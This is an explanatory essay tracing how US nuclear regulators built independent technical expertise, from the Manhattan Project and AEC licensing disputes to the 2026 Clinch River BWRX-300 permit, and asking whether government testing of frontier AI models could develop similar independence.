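# The independent expertise of nuclear regulators, its origin in state programmes, and whether AI oversight could have an equivalent

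## What it means for a regulator to depend on the companies it regulates

A nuclear regulator is the government body that decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since January 1975. Its staff judge private vendors' designs, so they need to understand what the vendors understand, such as how fuel behaves when it overheats or how fast water leaves a broken pipe. Government programmes produced much of the early knowledge, because the American state built reactors for weapons and submarines before any electric utility owned one. By contrast, companies created frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, and since 2023 governments have mostly tested models that the companies agreed to share.

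A reactor regulator who doubts a vendor's claim can have a government laboratory run its own experiment. The government-owned Idaho laboratory once ran a small reactor called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), where engineers let the cooling water escape on purpose and recorded what happened, without needing any vendor's permission. The NRC lists several technical reports that compare a computer model of reactor accidents with LOFT's measurements.

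AI testers are in a harder position than nuclear regulators because they want to know about one particular model. Heat and water behave the same way in Idaho as in a power station, but an experiment on last year's model reveals only so much about this year's, so the developer has to hand over the new one. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute, and the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute tests models by voluntary arrangement and could not order the companies to provide them. Washington dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

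### What can go wrong in a reactor

A power reactor uses heat from a chain reaction in uranium to boil water. The uranium fuel sits in the reactor's core, sealed in thin metal tubes called cladding. A coolant, which is ordinary water in American power stations, flows through the core and carries the heat away. Control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the radioactive fragments it leaves behind go on decaying and producing heat. In the first moments after shutdown, they give off six or seven percent of full power. For the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi whose core produces 870 megawatts of heat, that is around 55 megawatts. A day later the core still gives off about 4 megawatts, enough to boil away some six tonnes of water an hour.

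A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Without enough water to carry away the decay heat, the fuel cladding gets hotter until it fails and releases radioactive material. US rules cap the cladding temperature at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 Celsius. In most plants, an emergency core cooling system keeps the core below that limit by forcing water back in. The BWRX-300 relies more on keeping the water it has, using valves close to the reactor vessel that shut to seal it off. These valves do not close automatically for pipe breaks narrower than three-quarters of an inch, so the plant then depends on cooling the vessel and lowering its pressure.

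The BWRX-300 reactor sits inside a containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight structure. The NRC's *Engineered Safety Features*, a chapter of its 2026 review of the design, describes the containment as the final barrier against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. It must hold for at least 72 hours without anyone taking action.

Nobody will break a pipe in a working power station to test whether the plant is safe, so the case for its safety rests on calculation. Engineers simulate such a break with computer programs called safety codes, which they check against experiments on smaller rigs such as LOFT.

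### How a licence review works

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, wants to build a BWRX-300 reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. Its application went through every stage of an American construction review in 2025 and 2026.

The review starts with the applicant's own safety analysis. In May 2025, TVA submitted a preliminary one that listed the failures it had considered and described how the plant would respond. TVA sorted the failures by how often they might happen, from more than once in a hundred years of operation to less than once in a hundred thousand. It did this by judgement and promised calculated frequencies at a later stage. The NRC staff's evaluation, *Safety Analyses*, opens with thirteen supporting technical reports, nearly all from the vendor or its fuel affiliate.

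The staff then ask questions, many of them small. For example, they asked TVA to specify the filler metal for its welds, and TVA added a table. They also audit the engineering calculations behind the application. In this audit they noticed that several calculations were labelled for a different plant, the BWRX-300 under construction at Darlington in Ontario, and TVA had to confirm in writing that both plants share one standard design. The staff declined to endorse the vendor's new framework for organising its safety case, judged the design against the existing rules instead, and listed analysis methods that TVA must improve before the reactor can run.

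The staff may also do their own calculation or experiment, called a confirmatory analysis, to check the applicant's. The NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a guide for reviewers, lists grounds for doing one, including a novel feature with no regulatory precedent and a departure from accepted methods that raises fundamental concerns. A branch chief should approve both the work and the reason the application alone is not enough. Reviewers check only a sample of the applicant's analyses.

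For the BWRX-300, the NRC staff did some of this years before TVA applied. According to the NRC's evaluation of the vendor's method, the vendor had calculated how a pipe break would affect the containment, using a code called TRACG for the reactor vessel and another called GOTHIC for the containment. The staff then ran their own analyses with two other codes, TRACE and MELCOR, to confirm the result, and approved the method with four conditions.

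Congress also requires a review by outsiders, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). Its letter on Clinch River, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), supported the permit but named some gaps. Water moves through the BWRX-300's core by natural circulation, without pumps. Few such reactors have run, so engineers have little operating data to check the stability calculations and will have to get it from tests on the first plant. The committee also noted that at Fukushima an unexamined interaction had disabled the same kind of cooling condenser that this design relies on. TVA replied that its next application would cover a complete failure of the condensers.

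A public hearing followed in August 2026, and the NRC granted the construction permit in September, 14 months after the review began, as the agency announced in *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). TVA still needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. The commissioners could have stopped TVA from building the plant by refusing the permit, and that power backs every question the staff ask, even about details such as welds.

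NRC staff expected to spend about 16,500 hours and $1.4 million for contractors on the whole Clinch River construction permit review, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). Those hours equal eight or nine years of one person's work, which would not be enough to learn from scratch how reactors fail. The reviewers relied on codes, experiments and earlier approvals that had taken decades to build up.

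### What a national laboratory is

Much of that stock came from the NRC's Office of Research, which does or commissions the agency's own safety studies. In *Nuclear Research Programs To Ensure Public Health and Safety* (2001), the NRC gave the office's purpose as "independent information and expertise" and said that the Energy Department's national laboratories did most of the work, with universities and private firms doing the rest.

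The US government owns the sites and equipment of its national research laboratories and funds their work, but contractors run most of them. The contractor, which may be a university, a company or a non-profit, hires the scientists and manages the work under a contract that the government can later award to someone else. Union Carbide, a chemical manufacturer, ran the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee for more than thirty years. A partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle runs it now. When the contractor changes, most of the scientists stay and get a new employer.

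This puts a reactor specialist at Oak Ridge in an unusual position, as someone who is not a civil servant and works for neither the NRC nor a reactor vendor. Congress created the NRC by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010) dates the split to 1974. The laboratories ended up under the Energy Department, which also helps to develop new reactors, and the NRC is one of the laboratories' customers.

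### Five questions about dependence

"Dependence" can mean several things here, and it helps to ask about them separately:

1. Who produces the safety data?
2. Who owns the test facilities?
3. Who owns the calculation tools?
4. Who employs and pays the experts?
5. Can the regulator compel access?

A regulator can be independent of a company on one question but not on another. When the NRC staff checked the BWRX-300's containment, they used codes that the regulator controls, so they were independent of the vendor on the third question. They were not independent on the first, because the codes need inputs such as the size of the vessel and the width of the pipes, and for a reactor that nobody has built yet those numbers exist only in the designer's documents. The job aid describes this as one ordinary way of working, in which the staff take the design parameters from the application, feed them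 into a code and compare their results with the vendor's. If the vendor has got a dimension wrong, both calculations will contain the error and may still agree. A second calculation is good at catching a bad method, but catching a bad number requires someone to read the underlying records or, later on, inspect the plant.

NRC staff also may not use their own analysis as the official basis for a licensing decision. If their result differs seriously from the applicant's, they must ask the applicant to explain, and the NRC instructs them to base their conclusion only on information that the applicant has put on the formal record. The applicant therefore keeps the burden of showing that the plant is safe.

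The regulator's code, TRACE, shares an origin with TRACG, the code the vendor uses to check its reactor. Both descend from TRAC, a program that national laboratories began writing for the government in the 1970s. The regulator's need for outside data is even clearer with new fuels. FAST, the NRC's code for the behaviour of fuel rods, requires measured properties for each new cladding material, and the NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes the agency working with the Energy Department, the utilities' research institute EPRI and the fuel vendors to get them.

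The NRC can compel access because an applicant that will not answer its questions gets no licence. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, cannot do this. It works through voluntary agreements, as set out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Developers can still give it extensive access. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they pick. "Entirely" seems too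 strong for all testing, given the centre's evaluations, but none of those was a condition of a licence.

### Three explanations for the nuclear regulator's expertise

The familiar explanation is that the regulator's expertise came from the state's own programme. Congress gave the government a near monopoly of atomic technology in 1946 and opened it to private companies only in 1954, as Walker and Wellock (2010) recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had its own reactors and people who had run them, so it knew more about reactors than the first companies that applied to it for permission. If this explanation is right, the outlook for AI oversight is poor, because no government has an equivalent AI programme. The Clinch River review shows that nuclear regulators did depend on vendors to some extent, although people sometimes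 say they never did.

A second explanation attributes the regulator's independence to law and funding. A government that owns laboratories need not use them to challenge a vendor's claims, and the AEC had reasons not to. It had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties, together with its weapons work, proved incompatible within one agency. The public lost confidence in the AEC's safety programmes despite its expertise. On this view, independence came later, when Congress set up a separate regulator with a research office and continued to fund it. A legislature could do the same for a technology the state did not invent.

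It is also possible that nuclear regulators were never as independent as people remember. In the 1950s the AEC's staff reviewed information that applicants supplied, and in 2026 the NRC's staff still based their findings on what TVA had given them, on the record or in the audit. Experiments like LOFT mattered, but they tested general behaviour and the codes that predict it, not the particular plant a utility wanted to build. If so, AI testers, who can at least run the actual product when they get it, would be further behind nuclear regulators on legal power than on knowledge.

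The record can help distinguish these explanations. If independence came from the regulators' origin in state programmes, American officials should have had real independence well before 1974, and countries that bought their reactors abroad should have struggled to develop any. Law and funding are a better explanation if expertise grew with the new statute and shrank when research budgets fell. If the independence was always modest, government experts in the hardest disputes should have lacked data, or had it and been overruled. More than one explanation could be true, since a weapons programme may have trained the experts whom a later law freed to disagree.

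## From 1942 to 1965: a government monopoly opens to private companies

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret effort to build an atomic bomb, trained America's first reactor experts, many of whom worked for private companies at the time. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team, working for the project in Chicago, ran the first controlled chain reaction in a stack of graphite and uranium. The Army wanted reactors because they turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. It built a larger version of Fermi's stack at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to get design data, then three big water-cooled reactors at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium in quantity. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history by the NRC's own historians, gives isolation as a main reason for choosing both sites.

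The project also left the government with laboratories. In 1947 the AEC gave the title "national laboratory" to Oak Ridge and to Argonne, the successor to Fermi's Chicago laboratory. Alvin Weinberg, a later director of Oak Ridge, recalled in his foreword to Johnson and Schaffer's history of the laboratory that "no one really knew what a national laboratory was." The AEC soon made Argonne its main centre for reactor work, and some of its advisers doubted that Oak Ridge would last. Oak Ridge survived by taking on other problems. In the early 1950s it also ran a School of Reactor Technology, since the secrecy rules left almost nowhere else to learn the subject properly.

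### A monopoly that ran on contractors

Congress wrote those rules into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Only the government could own fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction, or the plants that made and used it. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, wrote after leaving office that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state". Everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors had to pass a security investigation, and atomic information became "restricted data", a new class of secret. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of eighteen members of Congress, oversaw the agency.

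The state owned the plants, but companies and universities ran them. Du Pont, the chemical manufacturer, built Hanford and operated it until General Electric took over in 1946. Its engineers insisted on about five hundred more fuel channels than the Chicago physicists' design called for. The first Hanford reactor shut down within hours of starting up in September 1944 because one of its fission products was absorbing neutrons. The spare channels let the operators load enough extra uranium to keep it running.

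The AEC's five commissioners kept this contracting system when they took over the Manhattan Project at the end of 1946. Hiring the contractors' scientists directly would have stalled the weapons programme, and none of the commissioners felt strongly that the change was worth making. Mazuzan and Walker point out that contracting was also the only practical way for industry to learn about reactors, because private ownership was banned.

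Westinghouse is the clearest case. In 1946 it sent two young engineers to Oak Ridge to work on a planned power reactor, which the AEC cancelled the next year. One of them, Nunzio Palladino, chaired the NRC in the 1980s. Westinghouse then worked on a submarine reactor for the navy under Captain Hyman Rickover, and a land-based prototype started up in March 1953. Later that year the AEC chose the company to design the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, with Rickover's group in charge. The AEC paid for and owned the reactor, while the local utility, Duquesne Light, owned the turbine and bought the steam.

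Shippingport used ordinary water under pressure to carry away heat and as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Gas, sodium and heavy water also had supporters, but ordinary water was further along because the navy had already paid to make it work.

Utilities without such contracts knew much less. In January 1951 the AEC started a programme that gave security clearances to engineers from interested companies, who could then survey the government's reactor data and report on whether a power station was feasible. Four groups took part at first, among them the chemical company Monsanto and a team from Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical. Their studies went slowly because they first had to learn the technology, and they were learning it from the agency that would later judge their licence applications.

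### Trials on paper

Until 1954 every American power reactor was a government project, so the AEC was judging its own work. In June 1947 it set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. Industry normally learns from its accidents, but one reactor accident could endanger a city, so, as Teller put it, "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and show why it could not happen. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they could, the designer's analysis had failed.

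The first engineer on the committee resigned after one meeting because he thought safeguards should come from experience. Teller's friends called the panel the Committee for Reactor Prevention. By 1951 the AEC had turned Teller's method into a standard document, the hazards summary report, which every contractor had to write before building. The report described the reactor and its site, listed the known hazards with the experiments and assumptions behind each estimate, and gave the damage to expect if the safeguards failed. Applicants today still begin with a similar document. In 1953 the AEC merged Teller's panel with a second one on reactor locations to form the ACRS.

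The committee's other protection was distance. In 1950 it proposed a rule of thumb for the radius of the zone around a reactor in which nobody should live:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

A 10-megawatt reactor produces 10,000 kilowatts. The square root is 100, so the radius is 1 mile. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, a normal size for a power station by the 1970s, the square root of 3,000,000 is about 1,732 and the radius is about 17 miles. The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area grows in proportion to the power, by almost a third of a square mile per megawatt. The 3,000-megawatt plant would need about 940 square miles, not much less than Rhode Island.

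That was fine for a government test reactor in the desert, but no utility could buy up so much land near its customers. Designers proposed strong steel containment as a substitute for distance, and the committee came to accept this during the 1950s. From then on, the safety of people living near a reactor depended less on their distance from it and more on calculations of what the containment could withstand.

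### Breaking reactors in Idaho

The AEC did have a place to stage some accidents. In 1949 it chose a stretch of Idaho desert near Arco for its reactor testing station. In 1953 Argonne's engineers set up a small reactor there in an open tank of water and deliberately made it run away by shooting a control rod out of the core.

They called these tests BORAX, for Boiling Reactor Experiment, and wanted to know whether water would stop a runaway chain reaction. Steam is a poor moderator, so when the water boils, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction should die. In test after test it did, without anyone intervening and without damage to the fuel.

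In July 1954, with the series finished, the engineers ejected a control rod that had a much larger effect on the reaction. Engineers measure a runaway by its period, the time in which the power grows about 2.7-fold. The period in this test was 2.6 thousandths of a second, a rate at which power multiplies some 15,000 times in a fortieth of a second. The engineers had built the reactor themselves and had already run it through many smaller bursts, and they expected this one to release about 80 megajoules. It released about 135, as much energy as 32 kilograms of TNT, which melted most of the fuel, burst the tank and threw the control-rod machinery into the air.

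The SPERT tests (Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests) made this systematic from 1955. Phillips Petroleum, an oil company, ran them for the AEC. The operators suddenly pushed a small reactor above its steady state by a measured amount and recorded how fast the power rose, where it peaked, how hot the fuel plates got and how much pressure built up in the water. Then they repeated the test with a bigger push or a different core. In November 1962 they deliberately destroyed one core in a test with a reactor period of 3.2 thousandths of a second. About fifteen thousandths of a second after the power peaked, molten fuel met the water and caused a steam explosion that wrecked the core. The Idaho station had already had a fatal accident in January 1961, when an operator at a small army reactor raised the central control rod too far and the explosion killed all three men on duty.

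In its ownership of test facilities, this is about as independent as a government can get. But the results were narrow, because the test cores were small, most had thin aluminium-clad plates unlike the fuel of a commercial power station, and a power surge is only one way to damage a reactor. Tests of cooling water loss came later and caused far more trouble.

BORAX was also development work. It helped persuade engineers that a reactor could safely boil water in its own core, a design General Electric went on to use in its commercial reactors, down to the BWRX-300 at Clinch River. According to Mazuzan and Walker, everyone concerned in the 1950s regarded safety research as inseparable from the research needed to make reactors work.

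### Three duties in one agency

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act ended the monopoly by letting companies own reactors and see much of the secret data. Walker and Wellock put more weight on the Cold War, and on the fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first with civilian nuclear power, than on the need for electricity, since the country had plenty of coal and oil. The AEC had to keep making weapons, promote the new industry and protect the public from its hazards.

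The members of the Joint Committee considered giving regulation to a separate agency but decided against it. Two agencies would have had to draw on the same small pool of technical people, and a conflict of interest within one agency seemed a minor drawback if development went faster. Most AEC officials worried more about regulating too much than too little. The commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, feared that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Congress had also told the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation consistent with public safety on reactors that counted as research and development, a category that included every reactor until the industry could compete on cost.

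In January 1955 the AEC offered to help companies willing to build nuclear plants. Its laboratories would carry out research on the companies' reactors, it would pay for some of the companies' own research through fixed-sum contracts, and it would lend them government-owned fuel free of charge for seven years. The companies would provide the capital and pay the other running costs. By August five companies or groups had plans for nuclear plants, two of them without this help.

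Congress borrowed the two-step licensing procedure from the 1934 law on broadcasting. A company first applied for a construction permit, and the AEC's staff and the ACRS reviewed the information it supplied about the site, the design and the safety features. The AEC could issue the permit before the design was final if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk, and leave unresolved questions for the second step, the operating licence. There were no general standards to apply, because the designs varied so much and there was so little experience with them. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the ACRS, told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

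Harold Price, a lawyer, ran the licensing office, which was also responsible for encouraging civilian uses of atomic energy. He expected to need only a small technical staff, competent enough "to understand what the people outside are saying". His hazards group joined the office in 1955 with one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries, and within a year it had fourteen professionals.

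Most of the people Price recruited had come through the state's own programme. Clifford Beck had worked on the Manhattan Project and at Oak Ridge before starting a nuclear engineering course at North Carolina State College. McCullough joined in the summer of 1956 as deputy director for hazards, on leave from Monsanto, and continued to chair the ACRS, which was supposed to give a separate opinion. Some of the committee's members were uneasy about him holding both posts.

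### The reactor at Lagoona Beach

The case that tested this arrangement began with Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison. He led the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of companies that wanted to build a 100-megawatt fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The site was seven miles from Monroe, Michigan, a city of twenty thousand, and about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo.

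A fast breeder has no moderator, so its neutrons stay fast, and enough of them strike ordinary uranium-238 to turn it into plutonium at least as quickly as the reactor uses up its fuel. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water, carries the heat away. The AEC estimated four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity, which would make this a 400-megawatt reactor with an exclusion radius of 6.3 miles under the 1950 rule. Cisler's company had 900 acres, the area of a circle two-thirds of a mile in radius, and planned a gastight steel containment.

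Knowledge of how to run such a reactor came largely from the government. Argonne had operated a small one in Idaho since 1951, the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, and the PRDC's designers used its results. Some of those results were worrying. A reactor's chain reaction should weaken as the core heats up, but under certain conditions this one's strengthened. On 29 November 1955 the Idaho team was testing that behaviour, at low power and with reduced coolant flow, when the power began to climb. The operator misunderstood an order and started to lower the control rods with the slow motor drive. The scientist in charge noticed and triggered the fast shutdown. The episode lasted about two seconds, and part of the core melted. Later analysis attributed the accident to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat.

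The PRDC applied for its construction permit in January 1956. In March one of its physicists described three hypothetical accidents to an ACRS subcommittee. In the first, the sodium boiled away and the surrounding material squeezed the core together, with a force equal to five tons of TNT. He had not yet worked out the energy of the other two. The full committee met on 3 June, and three days later McCullough wrote to the AEC's general manager. The committee knew of nothing to show that the reactor was unsafe, but it had "insufficient information" to give assurance that the PRDC could run it at that site without hazard to the public. It asked for a long list of experiments and wanted the AEC to push ahead with a second, larger breeder in Idaho, the only planned reactor that could give early experience of anything similar. The committee could not say whether even this work would provide the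 answers in time.

It is hard to judge how worried its members were. They had approved the letter unanimously, but Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who chaired the subcommittee, told the AEC's staff that he was about 95 percent confident that experiments would settle matters, and that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 percent. He then wrote that new technologies always bring surprises, "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can seriously affect safety, and that a prototype might reveal them but experiments on known problems would not.

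None of this was public until the AEC's own commissioners disclosed it. At a congressional budget hearing on 28 June, the chairman, Lewis Strauss, tried to show that private companies were making progress by saying he had accepted an invitation to the PRDC's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions into the record while asking for more research money.

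Clinton Anderson, the senator who chaired the Joint Committee, demanded the letter. The AEC offered it on 13 July with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. The governor of Michigan asked for a copy and did not receive one. Price and the commissioners had an argument for secrecy that deserves some weight. Advisers may stop voicing doubts if they expect them to be published, and a single letter could mislead out of context, because the staff and the advisory committee often went back and forth until both were satisfied.

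Meanwhile the PRDC promised to carry out many of the tests that the committee wanted, and Price's staff recommended the permit. In the first days of August the commissioners approved it by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional", although under AEC rules every construction permit was conditional. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, said, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do", since the AEC would normally want reasonable safety requirements met first. But waiting could delay an important programme, and he thought the chances of solving the problems were good. The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, four days before the groundbreaking, and released the ACRS letter in October.

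McCullough told his committee that the AEC had not gone against its advice, because the permit depended on the experiments, and the PRDC still needed a second licence to run the reactor. But by Vance's own account, the commissioners had lowered their usual standard to keep a programme moving. Price's office could not effectively challenge them. It had no research capability of its own, as Mazuzan and Walker note, and relied for most of its information on the ACRS, the company's designers and the AEC division responsible for developing reactors.

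The labour unions fought the permit in court, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the AEC. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side. The PRDC finished the reactor, and in October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium and part of the fuel melted. The radioactivity stayed inside the plant. The zirconium was a small part of the structure that did not appear on the 1956 list of problems, and its failure was the kind of surprise Brooks had described.

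The case is mixed evidence for the first of the three explanations, that expertise came from the state's own programme. The government knew things that the applicant did not, and the data behind the committee's doubts came from a government reactor that government contractors had run and damaged. But that knowledge had little influence in an agency that also had to get reactors built.

### Who would work for a separate regulator?

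Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and told the Joint Committee's staff to study whether to take regulation away from the agency. The staff met the same secrecy when they asked for the ACRS's reports on two ordinary water-cooled reactors. The AEC refused at first and released the reports only in late November. By then McCullough had telephoned the ACRS's members, who agreed to the release, and Vance had come to believe that without such reports the public would have to rely solely on the AEC's word.

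Anderson's staff concluded that a separate regulator was inadvisable for the time being. The main reason, Walker and Wellock report, was that it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. The best people wanted to build reactors, and almost all of them worked for the AEC or its contractors. Congress had the authority to create a separate regulator in 1957 and a recent scandal to justify it, so the staff's conclusion is evidence against the idea that a well-written law is enough to produce an independent regulator. Congress did not split the AEC until 1974, by which time the country had many more nuclear engineers.

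Anderson settled for smaller reforms. He proposed to make the ACRS a statutory body, publish its reports on licence applications and require a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three, but he attached them to an insurance bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted.

### Insurance and the worst case

Francis McCune, a General Electric manager, warned Congress in 1954 that a reactor accident could cost more than a company and its insurers were worth. American insurers then formed pools and offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever made available to any industry. The utilities said this was not enough. Consolidated Edison was willing to build its planned plant near New York City, but not to load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem.

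Nobody knew how much damage an accident might do. In May 1956 Libby told the Joint Committee that if a 100-megawatt reactor lost all its fission products, it might kill twenty to fifty people and do $50 million to $200 million in property damage. Anderson asked why the government could not then cap its share at $500 million. A month later the AEC explained that Libby had been counting megawatts of heat, whereas power stations are rated in megawatts of electricity. Damage from a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity could reach $900 million, and Consolidated Edison's plant would produce 265 megawatts. The committee kept the $500 million figure, which its staff director, James Ramey, had suggested with no hard evidence as the midpoint between zero and a billion. The AEC preferred no limit, arguing that no number had a sound basis.

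The bill stalled that summer in a fight over whether the government should build power reactors itself. Meanwhile the Joint Committee had asked for a proper study, and the AEC gave the job to Brookhaven, its national laboratory on Long Island, run by a group of universities. The report, published in March 1957 and usually known as WASH-740, assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat about thirty miles from a city of a million people. The reactor had run for 180 days, so it held a large stock of fission products. In the mildest case the containment held and nobody outside died. In the worst, half of the fission products escaped in bad weather, and Brookhaven's scientists estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. People might die up to 15 miles away, but the 1950 rule would have cleared residents from only the nearest seven miles.

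Brookhaven had no way to calculate how likely a major release was, so it asked experts. Their guesses ran from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per year for each reactor. With a hundred reactors operating, the most pessimistic guess comes to one chance in a thousand every year. Brookhaven did not need a vendor's permission to do this work, and the AEC published the numbers even though they did not help it promote nuclear power. They did, however, strongly support the case for government insurance, which the AEC wanted.

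In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. The government would cover up to $500 million in damages beyond the $60 million from private insurers. Together these came to 8 percent of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate, though Congress could vote to provide more. Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, had objected to the 1956 version, arguing that if hard-headed insurance companies would not take the whole risk, the public should not have to.

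Anderson's reforms became law with the insurance, so the ACRS now had a legal standing that no AEC chairman could remove, and its opinions were public. Congress also kept watch on the AEC. At hearings five years later, printed as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1962), Melvin Price remarked that the best way to get a decision out of the AEC seemed to be to schedule a hearing. By then the insurance scheme covered 61 licensed reactor operators, of which 34 were universities and other non-profit institutions and only 20 were private organisations. It also covered 59 AEC contractors.

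The new openness did not extend to the AEC's own studies. In 1964 and 1965, with the insurance law due for renewal, Brookhaven's scientists reworked their accident estimate for the much larger reactors that utilities were starting to order. Their worst cases now reached 45,000 deaths. The AEC sent the Joint Committee a short letter instead of a report, and Congress renewed the law in 1965. The public did not see the working papers until 1973.

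## From 1966 to 1974: the dispute over emergency cooling

The rush to larger reactors began in 1963, when General Electric offered to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to persuade other utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Walker and Wellock count four reactor orders in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity utilities bought.

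Vendors promised that bigger nuclear plants would make cheaper electricity, and their designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 units larger than Oyster Creek, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. The nuclear plants that utilities had run produced about 200 megawatts or less. Engineers had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, and until the mid-1960s this seemed to work.

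The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, so the caseload per person rose to roughly 4.7 times its earlier level. The workload probably grew even more than that, because the bigger reactors raised harder questions. The average construction permit review went from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

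### Why containment was no longer enough

The hardest of the new questions concerned decay heat. A common approximation is:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, t is the time in seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. A plant with about 1,000 megawatts of electrical output typically has a core that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat. If that core has run for a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, then an hour after shutdown, when t is 3,600, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference, 0.163, multiplied by 0.066 gives 0.0107, so the core still produces about 32 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of its full power. That is enough to boil away about 50 tonnes of water an hour. A day after shutdown the core still produces about 14 megawatts.

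Decay heat is the same percentage of full power in a reactor of any size, so it rises in proportion to power. A plant that generates 200 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 600 megawatts of heat, and an hour after shutdown its core would produce only about 6. Vendors did not enlarge their containment buildings in proportion.

Reactor experts expected the containment in older plants to hold even if the core melted through the bottom of its vessel, but they could not be sure of this in the new plants. The molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor and into the ground, which became known as the China syndrome because the fuel would be heading towards China. The fuel might also meet water and cause a steam explosion, or the hot metal might release hydrogen, which can also explode.

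The public's protection therefore depended much more on the emergency core cooling system, which had to stop the core from melting. In 1966 the AEC required larger systems in new plants such as Dresden III in Illinois, and a General Electric manager complained that vendors now had to design safety systems instead of power plants. Some of the older plants had "virtually no" emergency cooling, and the AEC's staff advised their owners to make studying the problem their top priority.

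### A task force with half its members from industry

The ACRS drafted a letter about core melting in the autumn of 1966, and the AEC responded by setting up a task force. Its chairman was William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge who had served on the ACRS. Six of the other members came from industry and five from national laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that Ergen warned the ACRS that this membership might make the report too optimistic. The AEC had asked for the report in about two months, but it took a year.

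The delay came partly from disagreement. Ergen and a minority of the members thought that many of the draft's conclusions about emergency cooling were "judgments rather than solid fact". They considered writing a dissenting statement but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revisions. The AEC then also asked for changes. James Ramey, formerly the Joint Committee's staff director and now a commissioner, feared that some passages would cause alarm if read out of context.

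Even so, the October 1967 report was the first official public statement that containment might fail after a loss-of-coolant accident. If the largest pipe broke and emergency cooling did not work, the molten core could get through the containment within a few hours to a few days. The task force judged, based on small laboratory experiments, that the existing cooling systems could be relied on to prevent this. The AEC's press release did not mention the report's findings, and the AEC withdrew the report number, which made the report harder to obtain.

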